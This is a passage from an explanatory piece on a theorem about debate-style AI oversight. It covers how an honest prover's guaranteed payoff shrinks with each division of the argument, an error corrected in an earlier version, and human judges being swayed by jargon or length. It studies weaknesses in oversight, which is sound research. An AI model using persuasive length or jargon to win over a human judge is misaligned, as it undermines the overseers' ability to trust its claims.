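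The guarantees also weaken quickly as arguments grow. An honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument divides. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the payoff is 1/4,096, on a scale where the final human judgment is worth up to 1. A training algorithm could have difficulty detecting such a small payoff amid ordinary noise. The computing power that the proof allows the estimator grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each step, and this factor is about a billion for ten parts.

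An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the new definition.

The theorem also assumes that people judge the final claim reliably. Dividing an argument makes that claim smaller, which should help, but it doesn't prevent jargon or extra length from making one side more convincing, an effect that Liu and colleagues found.
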